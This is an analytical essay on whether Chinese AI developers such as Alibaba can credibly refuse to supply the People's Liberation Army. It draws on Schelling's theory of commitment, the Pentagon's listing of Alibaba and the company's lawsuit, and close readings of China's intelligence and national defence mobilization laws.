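# Can firms under military-civil fusion credibly withhold AI from their militaries?

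## Military-civil fusion and what a believable refusal requires

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies so that each strengthens the other. The policy affects every Chinese technology company that does business abroad, because foreign governments suspect such companies of supplying the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Some of the companies deny it, which raises the question of whether anyone should believe a Chinese AI company that says it will not work for the PLA.

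Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen family of AI models, has come close to saying this. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on its 1260H list, a register of companies it says support China's military. Alibaba called the listing a mistake the next day and wrote in its *Statement on the Inclusion on the CMC List* (2026), published through the Hong Kong stock exchange, that it was not a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy". Two weeks later it sued. It told the court that its contracts and compliance policies explicitly prohibit military use and that it holds no military certifications or licences, according to Bernama's *Alibaba Sues Pentagon Over Chinese Military Company Designation* (2026).

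The Pentagon listed Alibaba on the grounds of affiliation. It held that Alibaba's indirect tie to the body that supervises China's state-owned enterprises and its tie to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made it a "military-civil fusion contributor", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Alibaba answered that every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry. "A regulator is not an affiliate," its lawyers wrote, as quoted in KIRO 7's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), an Associated Press story. In October the company won a ruling on a lobbying ban that comes with the listing, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reported.

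The lawsuit is about whether a label fits a US statute. It doesn't settle whether a company's refusal is believable, because a regulator can give a company orders without being its affiliate. To judge that, we need to know what military-civil fusion requires of companies and what would make a refusal credible.

### From civil-military integration to an "integrated national strategic system"

The policy began before it was called military-civil fusion. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration, which encouraged state-owned defence firms to make civilian and dual-use goods. According to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, the aim was to lift the civilian economy and make the defence sector more efficient. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* reports that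 Deng put the civilian economy first because Mao's policies had devastated it.

Hu Jintao changed the term in 2007, when he urged the Communist Party's 17th Congress to "take a path of military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics". *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the change as substantive, with closer coordination, a more even balance between the military and civilian sides, and comprehensive integration instead of simple combination.

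Xi Jinping then raised fusion to a national strategy. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, dates the strategy to 2015 and describes its goal as a single national strategic system that builds economic and defence strength together. In 2017 the Party set up a central commission for fusion with Xi as its director. That year Xi also began to speak of an "integrated national strategic system", a phrase that has since largely replaced "military-civil fusion".

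Scholars differ on why Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, argues that the authorities censored it in 2019 because their policy documents and trade fairs promoting fusion had alarmed other governments. Cheung searched major Chinese media and defence outlets for the new phrase and found fewer than 20 mentions a year on average between 2017 and 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had used it in a speech to military delegates. Cheung sees the new programme as a larger successor to fusion, overseen by the same commission. McFaul and colleagues agree that officials use the older label less, at least in public, but call the reasons unclear and see no change in the goals for the defence sector. Either way, because officials themselves now seldom use the term, a company's denial of any part in "military-civil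 fusion" would mean more if it named the activities it was denying.

Sources disagree more deeply about what the policy does to a firm. Fortune (2026) says that under the policy Beijing "mandates private-sector collaboration with the country's armed forces", and that on this basis the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2023) thought it "certainly feasible" for the Party-state to coerce companies into handing over technology, but doubted that coercion could work as a system or at scale, and found that the policies rely mainly on incentives and reform. Most of the instruments Kania describes are ways to attract suppliers. The PLA opened a procurement website to new companies in 2015, and in 2017 it created a rapid-response unit for commercial technology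 that resembles the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Local governments launched investment funds, one of which reportedly reached about 30 billion yuan in its first round, and the armed services run contests for unmanned vehicles.

A company that promises to turn the PLA away is promising to disobey the state if Fortune's description is right, but to pass up a sale if Kania's is. Which of these it is promising may also change from year to year. Cheung counts preparation for wartime among the central purposes of national strategic integration, including plans that would let the defence establishment draw smoothly on the country's transport and communications. A firm might therefore be free to decline in peacetime and lose that freedom in a crisis.

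### What makes a promise credible

The standard account of commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which starts from the paradox that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves nothing, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Refusing to pay more is now in his own interest, and he only has to show the seller that it is.

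A promise uses the same device for a different purpose. Schelling points out that the "right" to be sued gives corporations the power to make promises, since nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if it could not be sued. A party may be unable to make a credible promise, however sincere it is, if the law will not enforce the agreement, if it has no assets to lose, or if it has no audience before which to stake its reputation.

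Here, a promise is credible if outsiders have reason to believe the promiser will keep it under pressure. An AI company's promise to withhold its technology from its own country's military must pass three tests to be credible.

The first test is whether the firm can refuse. Schelling saw a weakness in the house-buyer's bet. The seller can pay the third party to release the buyer, so the bet only moves the bargaining to someone the buyer hopes will be harder to reach. A Chinese company that forbids military use in its contracts with foreign customers has moved the bargaining to people Chinese officials cannot easily pressure. If it forbids military use by a resolution of its own board, it has moved the bargaining to people they can easily pressure. Alibaba's statement that its board is independent is therefore relevant to this test but does not settle it, because the directors may have no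 military ties and still be unable to resist an order.

The second test is whether the firm's refusal keeps the AI from the military. Schelling gives the example of an island that two rival countries both want to keep free of armed forces, and remarks that they may have to make the island itself useless. Intentions did not matter in that case, and they may not matter with software, because a company can keep its word while soldiers use its product every day.

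The third requirement is visibility. Schelling says a pledge of reputation works only if both the promise and the outcome are publicly known. As a partial remedy, he suggests writing the bargain in terms of something people can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. A promise of "no military licence" is easier to check than one of "no military use", because a licence either exists or does not. This makes Alibaba's claim about licences more useful than its broader ones, though it also covers less, since a product can reach the PLA without a licence.

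A firm's promise can pass the tests of choice and visibility but fail the test of effect. Such a promise is believable, but it does not keep AI from the military.

### The routes by which a military gets AI

The result of the effect test depends on the route. The five routes below are ordered roughly from most to least developer control.

- Contract. The military, or a defence company working for it, buys a model or a service from the developer. McFaul and colleagues traced this route through PLA award notices. A developer that can refuse at all can close it by not bidding.
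- Online access. A military user opens an account with a chatbot, or pays to send requests to a model on the developer's servers, as any customer would. The developer can ban such users, provided that it recognises them.
- Reseller or integrator. Another company licenses the model, builds it into a product and sells the product to the military. The developer can forbid this in the licence, but it is not present at the sale.
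- Downloaded weights. Where the developer has published a model's trained parameters (an open-weight model), anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The developer receives no request that it could turn down.
- Requisition. The state takes compulsory, temporary use of private property, such as a data centre, and pays compensation. A refusal does not stop it.

The PLA's ability to use downloaded weights already matters for Alibaba. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, describes a report by two US House committees that cites PLA procurement records. According to the report, the PLA sought servers able to run Qwen and models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, for a command system, and explored running Qwen and other models on isolated internal networks. What Alibaba told the court about its contracts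 could be true even if the PLA uses Qwen to train its cyber units, because a buyer of servers needs no contract with the model's developer, and a model on an isolated network sends nothing back to that developer.

### When a firm keeps its word

Choice and visibility pull against each other in a way that a little arithmetic makes clearer. Take a firm that has promised not to supply its military and that now receives a request. Let R be the military revenue it gives up by refusing, p the chance that the state punishes the refusal, and S the size of the punishment. Let d be the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and H the harm to the firm if they do, in lost customers, sanctions or reputation. A firm that weighs only these costs keeps its promise when

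R + p·S < d·H

The left side is the expected cost of refusing, and the right side is the expected cost of giving in and perhaps being caught.

For illustration, suppose R is 10, p is 0.5, S is 100 and H is 200. The firm's expected loss from refusing is then 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. If outsiders have a one in ten chance of discovering a breach, the firm expects to lose 0.1 × 200 = 20 by giving in, so it breaks its word. If they have an even chance, it expects to lose 100, so it keeps its word. The two losses are equal when the chance of discovery, d, is 0.3. The firm's decision changes between the two cases only because outside scrutiny is better in the second, while the character of the firm and the state stays the same.

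In this example, most of what the firm loses by refusing comes from the punishment, which is probably realistic for a large company. McFaul and colleagues found that the PLA's AI award notices for 2023 and 2024 that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, spread over a great many suppliers. Secret contracts would add to that, but Alibaba does not need the money, and if it ever gave in, fear of the state would be the likelier reason.

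Scrutiny has limits too. If S rises to 400, the firm loses 210 by refusing, which is more than H, so it gives in even if discovery is certain. Secrecy weakens scrutiny further, because a state willing to threaten a company can usually also classify the work, so d falls as p·S rises.

The harm H should count only what the firm loses because it broke its promise. Suppose that 120 of the 200 comes from a foreign blacklist, and that the foreign government lists the firm whether or not it supplies the military. H is then only 80. At an even chance of discovery, the expected loss is 40, which is less than the refusal cost of 60, so the firm now breaks the promise it kept when H was 200. If the Pentagon could list almost any Chinese company, as Fortune suggests, then a list that doesn't distinguish firms that refuse from firms that comply removes part of the reason to refuse.

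This crude model leaves out managers who would accept a loss on principle and employees who might leave or leak. Schelling argued that a commitment works only if the other side can see it, but outsiders cannot find the model's quantities on a balance sheet. To decide whether to trust a firm, they have to guess at p and S, often from cases in which the state applied pressure in private.

The condition also assumes that the firm decides whether the military gets the model. That assumption holds when the state threatens a fine or the loss of licences, because the firm can still refuse and accept the penalty. It fails when officials enforce an order directly, by taking over the servers or standing over the engineer who copies the weights, because the management's preferences then no longer matter. The military gets the model whatever the value of d, which affects only whether the world finds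 out. If d is 0.1, the world probably never hears of it, and if d is 1, it hears at once. The rival views differ most sharply on whether China's intelligence and mobilization laws expose AI developers to this kind of direct enforcement.

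## The view that no Chinese firm can refuse

Some analysts argue from the text of Chinese statutes that AI developers are exposed to direct enforcement, so a company has no legal power to keep a promise to withhold its models from the PLA, even if its managers mean it. Murray Scot Tanner, who studies China's security services, made an early version of this argument in 2017, and US counterintelligence officials have since used it to warn American businesses. Samantha Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* applied it explicitly to AI models. These arguments do not all rely on the same law, and the laws cover different things.

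### The intelligence and security laws

The most cited law is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret whatever they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organizations and citizens for necessary support. Other articles let officers enter restricted premises, read files, and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Under article 28, the police or the state security organs may warn a person who obstructs intelligence work or detain that person for up to 15 days, and serious obstruction can lead to prosecution.

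Tanner explained why this seemed new in a Lawfare article, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law: From Defense to Offense*. Earlier Chinese security laws had mostly obliged companies to help the state protect itself. Tanner argued that the 2017 law moved the balance towards offence because it required companies to provide access and support when the agencies gather intelligence. In 2023 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates US counterintelligence, warned American companies that a group of Chinese laws, including this one, gives Beijing wider legal grounds to access data that firms hold in China.

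Three more statutes impose similar duties. The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and organizations to give necessary support and assistance to the police, the state security organs and "relevant military organs". The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security organs when they protect national security or investigate crimes. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when those bodies retrieve data for the same purposes, and fines companies that refuse 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

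A fine of 500,000 yuan is trivial for a company like Alibaba, but holders of the view can reply that it is never the whole punishment, since managers also face detention and the company depends on the state for its licences. A firm also could not expect much from a lawsuit. As Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* observes, Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party, so the words "in accordance with law" protect a company only as far as officials want them to. The secrecy duty in article 7 also bars a company that has helped the intelligence services from telling its customers.

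These statutes don't show that no firm can refuse the PLA, because they concern intelligence and security work, and none of them obliges a company to sell the PLA a product or train a model for it. Showing that would require a law about supplying the armed forces. The National Intelligence Law does count the military's own intelligence organs among the agencies that may ask for help, so a PLA intelligence unit that wanted a developer's help in sorting intercepted messages could plausibly rely on article 14. But a logistics command that wanted a planning tool, or a drone unit that wanted targeting software, would have to stretch "intelligence work" a long way. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, reads article 7 even more narrowly.

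### The law that does reach military supply

China's National Defense Mobilization Law governs mobilization, the legal process that turns civilian resources to defence use when the state declares a threat. In *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Thorne (2024) said that the system under the original 2010 law coordinated economic development with expected wartime needs and let authorities requisition public and private resources in a crisis. The legislature adopted a revised law on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

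Hoffman wrote about the April draft of this revision shortly after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. The draft called for a data system that would show the authorities what resources they could draw on, which depends on the companies that build and run the country's digital infrastructure. It extended older duties to stockpile and to supply the military first, so that they covered data and software as well as equipment and energy. It also promoted common technical standards for civilian and military systems, which make conversion faster. Hoffman concluded that this legal structure makes a model like Kimi K3 "a mobilizable asset", and that the requirement that critical technology serve both civilian and military purposes is permanent because firms must be ready at all times.

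Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the enacted articles require, of whom, and when.

### Who can start mobilization

The enacted text appears in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), a page on a website of the Party's propaganda department. Article 2 defines mobilization as the use of necessary, lawful measures to convert economic and social strength into defence strength, in response to threats to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests. The April draft did not define mobilization. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026) reported that the definition is the law's first.

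The important addition is "development interests". A Taiwanese report, yam News' *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), takes the phrase to cover China's overseas interests, its economic development and the security of its technology supply chains. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) infers that Beijing could now invoke the law short of war. The text allows that reading, since a foreign embargo on chips could threaten development interests without any fighting. The 2010 law already protected "unity", although the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) counts threats to it as a new ground, aimed at Taiwan.

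Under article 13, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides on national or partial mobilization, and the president then issues the order. Article 14 provides a faster route when a direct threat needs an immediate response. The State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, may then, without a prior vote, take any of the law's measures that the emergency requires. They must report to the Standing Committee at the same time, but the article sets no deadline for legislators to approve or reject the measures.

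The 2010 law had the same emergency route. The legislature does not resist the Party anyway, so the route matters mainly because it affects the notice everyone else gets. When the Standing Committee decides and the president issues an order, a Chinese AI firm's foreign customers can see that the firm's legal position has changed. Under the emergency route, Article 14 requires a report to the Standing Committee but no announcement, so they might find out late.

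### What a firm owes in peacetime

Article 10 requires organizations and citizens to complete mobilization preparation work in peacetime, in accordance with law. After the state decides to mobilize, they must complete the mobilization tasks that it prescribes. The article does not specify any preparation work, so the content of the peacetime duty comes from the other articles.

Articles 7 and 8 have drawn the most attention from people who follow AI. Under Article 7, the state builds a data system for mobilization and collects and uses, "in accordance with law", data closely related to mobilization. Under Article 8, it promotes advanced technology in mobilization and develops mobilization forces in emerging fields. Xu Kui of the PLA's National Defence University and Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law explained both articles to the military reporter 佟 (2026) in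 *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*. Xu listed AI among the emerging fields, along with space, cyberspace, the ocean and biology. Li said the provisions extend mobilization beyond people, goods and money to data support, the allocation of computing power and network defence.

Chinese experts agree with Hoffman that the law covers AI, but both articles are addressed to the state, and neither orders a company to hand anything over. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from a firm that sells intelligence on Chinese companies, claims that article 7 removes any meaningful legal barrier between civilian firms and the military's data needs. That overstates the article, because the power to demand a particular dataset still has to come from another provision or another law. Xu described article 8 as a general basis for more detailed rules on emerging fields,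 and once officials write those rules, they may well bind AI companies directly.

Article 26 already requires firms to answer surveys of mobilization potential, which are inventories of what the state could call on in a war. Anyone surveyed must supply the requested material truthfully, accurately, completely and on time. Xu pointed out that this duty is new. An AI developer might have to report how many accelerator chips it runs, where they are, and who can operate them.

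Chinese planners regard the survey duty as the weak point of the whole system. Domino Theory reports that Dong Fang Hong, a Beijing defence think tank, argued in an article that resources nobody can quickly identify, organize and legally allocate are "just potential resources and not actual defense capabilities". It also cites an estimate by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology that China's drone industry, with about 70 percent of the world's production capacity, could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime needs. Answering the survey makes a firm easier to mobilize, even though the firm has not supplied the PLA with anything.

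Articles 27 to 29 could go much further. They require construction projects and important products "closely related to national defence" to meet defence requirements, but only those listed in an official catalogue. The state's economic planning agency and organs of the Central Military Commission draft the catalogue, and the State Council and the Commission approve it. For a listed product, military organs state their requirements, officials consult them on the design, and the maker must follow defence standards where civilian ones fall short. If the catalogue came to include AI data centres or large models, their developers would have to build to military requirements in peacetime and would find it very hard to honour a promise to keep the military out of their products.

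The stockpiling duty in Hoffman's argument comes from Article 47. Units that undertake military research, conversion to military production, expanded output or maintenance must store the equipment, materials, technology, data and software that their mobilization tasks need. They must also form specialist teams, prepare plans and hold regular drills. The duty applies in peacetime, but only to units that undertake such tasks. Article 48 directs the state to use market mechanisms and to "encourage and support" organizations to help build this reserve capacity. That wording supports Kania's finding that fusion policy works mainly through incentives, and it would be odd in a law that already obliged every capable firm to join.

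### What a firm owes after mobilization begins

Article 49 takes effect once the state decides to mobilize. Units with military production tasks must then deliver on time, according to their procurement contracts and the requirements of conversion or expansion. Any unit that supplies them with energy, equipment, materials, technology, data or software must give them priority. The state compensates units for direct economic losses from the military production tasks.

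The second ring probably matters more for an AI developer. Suppose a developer refuses all military work but sells model access to an industrial software firm that has a contract to design missile parts. In peacetime, the developer could cancel the firm's account. After mobilization, article 49 would require the developer to serve that firm ahead of its other customers.

The state can also take property outright. The 2010 law provided for requisition, which is temporary, and the revised chapter 10 adds expropriation, in which the state takes ownership. The title of the enacted chapter names both, although the Institute for the Study of War reported that expropriation had replaced requisition. China's National Defence Law had already let the state do both for mobilization.

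Under the April draft, reproduced in the legislative tracking site NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, governments from the county level up could requisition civilian resources after a mobilization decision if stockpiles could not meet the need in time. A PLA unit would submit a request, and the government would take the property, register it and issue a receipt. Every organization and individual had a duty to accept. The draft exempted household necessities and institutions such as orphanages and care homes, but had no exemption for an AI company with a policy against military use. Datenna describes the enacted exemptions in similar terms.

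The officials who would do this are already in place. Lianhe Zaobao reported that provinces, cities and counties began opening mobilization offices in late 2022, many of them built from old civil air defence offices.

The law covers people as well as property. Under the draft, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owed "defence service", which includes supporting military operations. The age limits did not apply to specialists whose skills a task required. Companies in telecommunications, network security and other sectors had to provide this service, and to organize and train support teams for it in peacetime. Teams that supported combat would work under military command. Datenna reports the same list of sectors in article 60 of the enacted law. AI development is not on the list, but Alibaba runs a very large cloud business and sells network security services, so it would find it hard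 to argue that it falls outside the listed sectors.

### The penalty for refusing

Under Article 77 of the April draft, the authorities could punish an enterprise for, among other things, refusing or deliberately delaying military procurement, or supplying goods or services that fell short of the procurement requirements. The government would first order the firm to correct itself by a deadline. If the firm did not, the government would compel it to perform its duty and could fine it. The article did not specify the size of the fines.

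The fine matters less than the compulsion. Paying it would not have ended the matter, because the government could still enforce the duty.

Accounts of the enacted law agree with the draft that refusal can be punished. Onlinekhabar's *China's new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war* reports that those who refuse orders or deliberately cause delays could face penalties and fines, and the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine lists fines, administrative penalties and criminal penalties for refusing to provide resources. Neither quotes the item on procurement. That item very probably survives in some form, because the 2010 law already punished enterprises that refused or deliberately delayed military orders, with the same sequence of deadline, compulsion and optional fine, and legislators who were widening the state's powers had little reason to drop it.

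Read literally, the draft's item on procurement might let officials punish a company that declines a PLA tender in peacetime, because the item lacks the words "after the state decides to implement national defence mobilization", which limit several other offences. But the same list punishes firms for refusing requisition, also without those words, although the draft generally allowed requisition only after a mobilization decision. The missing phrase is therefore weak evidence that the procurement item applies in peacetime. A penalty also requires a breach of duty, and no article of the draft obliged an ordinary company to accept a military order in peacetime.

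Article 380 of China's Criminal Law punishes units that refuse or deliberately delay military procurement orders "in wartime" when the circumstances are serious. The unit pays a fine, and the managers responsible face up to five years in prison, or more if the consequences are grave. A separate article punishes wartime refusal of military requisition. Neither article applies to a company that turns down a military contract in peacetime.

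### Who "undertakes" a military task

The duties to stockpile and produce apply to units that "undertake" military tasks. Articles 47 to 49 do not specify how a unit comes to undertake one.

On one reading, a unit undertakes a task by agreeing to it. The wording of article 49, which refers to procurement contracts, and article 48, which refers to market mechanisms and encouragement, supports this. A developer that never signs anything with the military or its suppliers would then stay outside these duties, apart from the second ring. On the other reading, the state assigns the tasks. Under article 46, government and military departments decide what kinds of reserve capacity the country needs and where, and article 10 requires organizations to complete whatever tasks the state prescribes after mobilization. Converting civilian factories would also make little sense as a wartime tool if every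 factory could decline.

Both readings can be right at different times. Before mobilization, the text suggests that a firm's duties depend on its agreement. Afterwards, article 10 imposes a duty to accept that does not depend on any earlier contract. Hoffman's claim that AI developers are directly accountable to wartime planning therefore accurately describes what they would face after a mobilization decision. It describes their duties today less well, because a firm that has taken on no military task has nothing to stockpile under article 47.

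### Are model weights "civilian resources"?

Mobilization could give the PLA priority service from an AI company, but a military would probably rather have the model's weights. Whether the state could requisition them depends on the definition of civilian resources. The April draft defined these as the "facilities, equipment, sites and other materials" that organizations and individuals own or use for production, services and daily life. Datenna's summary of the enacted chapter mentions facilities, equipment, vehicles and premises.

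Taken literally, the definition leaves out model weights. Its word for "materials", *wuzi*, ordinarily means physical goods. When the drafters wanted to include intangible things, they named them, as in the articles on stockpiling and priority supply, which list technology, data and software separately from equipment and materials. The rules on return also suggest that the drafters had physical goods in mind. The draft required officials to return requisitioned resources after use and restore anything they had modified. That makes sense for a ship or a warehouse, but less sense for a file, because the government can return it and keep a copy.

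This gives a developer little protection, because the state has other ways to get the weights. A data centre is a facility full of equipment, and officials who requisition one get the disks that store the weights. The National Defence Law extends expropriation and requisition to "other property", a broader term than "materials". The draft let the authorities control information networks during mobilization and take any "other special measures" they needed. According to Datenna, the final law requires special measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely, but a government at war would easily meet that standard. The state could also call up the engineers who know how to run the model.

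One form of refusal might still work. As in Schelling's island example, a developer could delete its weights before officials came for them. But it would have to find every copy and act against its shareholders' interests, perhaps at the risk of prison, so no outsider could count on it to do this.

### How far the view reaches

The view that no Chinese firm can refuse is correct for wartime, however lawyers would settle the law's ambiguous wording. Domino Theory reports that Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security consultancy, called the revised law a "blank check" because it lets the authorities take over any company in China that they consider necessary, whether state-owned, private or foreign-invested. The state-backed *Global Times* responded by accusing the law's critics of hyping a China threat, which does not address what the law allows.

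Even without such a law, a government at war would find a way to compel companies. Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, recalls that Moscow was unprepared for the resistance it met in Ukraine and spent the following year improvising. In 2023 it put the Russian subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management". China has already written into law powers that Russia improvised, which makes them quicker to use. But legal power over a company does not by itself give the military a working system, and the drone estimate shows how large that gap can be. AI may be easier than drones to convert to military use, since a model needs no new production line, only computers and people who can run it.

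The statutes do not prove that no firm can refuse to supply the military in peacetime. A Chinese AI company must assist intelligence work, answer surveys of its mobilization potential, meet defence requirements for any product in the official catalogue, and keep much of this secret. But no article of these laws obliges a firm with no military tasks to bid for a PLA contract or accept one. Hoffman's conclusion that dual use is a permanent condition is right about readiness and about how the state regards the technology, but it does not mean that a firm must supply the military now.

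A Chinese developer can credibly promise not to sell to the PLA in peacetime, because the law allows it to keep that promise, but it cannot credibly promise that its models will never serve the PLA. A ban on military use in its customer contracts, like the one Alibaba described in court, does not change that, because the ban binds customers and not the state. Even the promise not to sell lasts only until mobilization, which the State Council and the Central Military Commission can bring forward without a vote.

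## The view that firms keep room to decline

China's security and mobilization laws leave a company free to turn down PLA contracts in peacetime. Some scholars think companies have even more room to refuse, arguing that the duty to help the intelligence services is weaker than it looks and that the state attracts most of its military suppliers rather than compelling them. None of them thinks a company can defy the Communist Party and win, but they think officials seldom give a company an order it would have to defy.

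### How much article 7 demands

Jeremy Daum, who founded the website China Law Translate, made the legal case there in a 2024 essay. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law creates a duty to assist intelligence work, but Daum points out that the article has no enforcement mechanism. The law penalizes people who obstruct intelligence work, and a company that merely declines to help has not obviously obstructed it. The words "in accordance with law" also tie the duty to other statutes, possibly including the one that protects personal information.

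The law does not define "intelligence" either. Daum thinks the best clue is article 11, which describes the information the agencies should collect. It must concern conduct that endangers national security or interests and involves foreign groups, and the agencies must want it in order to prevent, stop or punish that conduct. On this reading, an AI developer might at most have to hand over the chat logs of a user whom the police suspect of working for a foreign service.

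The scope of the duty then depends on what counts as endangering national security. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, shows that Chinese officials take a broad view. Rules from 2017 under the Counter-Espionage Law cover publishing information that might harm state security, and official spokespeople have called foreign descriptions of China's human rights record a distortion of facts. A May 2017 draft of article 7 listed companies, parties, state organs and others, while the final text has only "organizations", which Carlsson takes as a deliberate choice to leave none out.

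Carlsson's more important point is that the duty comes from power relations and custom rather than the law. The 2017 law confirmed an existing practice, so a loophole in its text releases nobody. Daum would not disagree, since *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* concedes that a company could hardly resist a direct request from the police or the security services. Daum's reading defeats the argument that article 7 by itself turns every Chinese company into an arm of the intelligence services, but it does not show that a company could refuse such a request.

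### What keeps firms out of military work

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai make the argument from practice in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They were answering senior American officials such as Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, who had said in January 2020 that Chinese companies must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". They found no statute that required this. The 2017 amendment that the investor Peter Thiel had apparently cited was to the Party's constitution, which binds only Party members, and it merely lists fusion among several strategies.

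China's legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda as early as 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but the draft stalled. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law held fusion back. For example, joint projects lacked clear rules on intellectual property, which matter most when firms can choose whether to join.

The PLA's procedures also kept firms out. A private company could spend 1 million yuan and several years on the licences for military work, and only about 1,000 private companies held the main weapons licence in 2016. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of private high-tech firms did any defence work, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Officials have since simplified the process, and Kania thought in 2023 that the share had probably grown.

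These figures are weak evidence that firms refuse. Many of the other 98 percent probably had nothing the PLA wanted, or could earn more from civilian customers.

The licensing rules also complicate Alibaba's defence. According to CNAS, companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not at that time obtain the licences needed to take full part in fusion. If that rule still applies, Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, may hold no military licences because officials would not grant them, whatever its managers want. But officials can make exceptions for firms they value, and a firm can make itself eligible. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left its American stock exchange and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty.

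The state offers firms money and status to draw them in. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 investment funds for fusion since 2015, with a planned total of about $68.5 billion, though some funds may have announced more than they raised. Officials praise certain private companies as models of fusion, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek belong to a "national team" for AI. The state can also make cheap finance depend on serving the Party's goals, and this incentive would be much like a threat to a company that stood to lose its loans for declining military work.

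Kania and Laskai accept that the Party-state needs no law to take a technology it wants. They doubt that coercion works as a general policy, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and threats cannot make all of them innovate together. Their argument is weaker for AI models. They allow that officials can use coercion selectively to get particular inventions, and a leading model is such an invention, which a handful of companies can make. The PLA would need only one of them to give in. Forcing the developer's engineers to adapt and update the model well would be harder, so the company would keep some leverage even after handing over the weights.

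Low participation does not mean that fusion has failed. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, holds that fusion has accelerated the PLA's modernization. This is compatible with the 2 percent figure because, as Kania noted, a few capable contributors can matter more than many weak ones.

### Huawei's legal opinions

Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, has already used an argument like Daum's to try to win foreigners' trust. Foreign governments feared that Chinese law could force it to spy through the networks it built. Huawei commissioned a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the US telecoms regulator in May 2018. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law authorizes officials to demand a backdoor, a hidden way into the equipment. It also argued that intelligence officers may not make companies act against their "legitimate interests",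 and that the National Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad.

Huawei also told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion. Yang (2019), in the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, reported that Clifford Chance believed the opinion "provides a sound analysis" but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, from Sinopsis, a Czech-based project on China, quotes the review's own disclaimer that it should not be read as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. A Huawei executive in Poland nevertheless called such advice "independent legal opinions".

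Sinopsis also found that one of the opinion's authors was a Party member whom the Party had honoured as an outstanding lawyer. Party membership does not make the analysis wrong. The bigger problem is that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison, so a Beijing firm could hardly have published the opposite conclusion. Foreign readers could therefore learn little from the conclusion it published.

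Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, published a detailed critique in March 2019. The blog post *Huawei* (2019) reproduces Clarke's summary and quotes the objection that the government can apply "a whole variety of pressures" well beyond criminal prosecution. Clarke told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, that Chinese courts do not check the state because they "are an arm of the state". Clarke also rejected the point about foreign subsidiaries, because Chinese officials can instruct the parent company, which controls the subsidiary. Carlsson agrees, and adds that a parent can put Chinese citizens in charge abroad, and that these citizens owe the duty to assist wherever they live. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese AI developer that served foreign customers through a subsidiary in Singapore.

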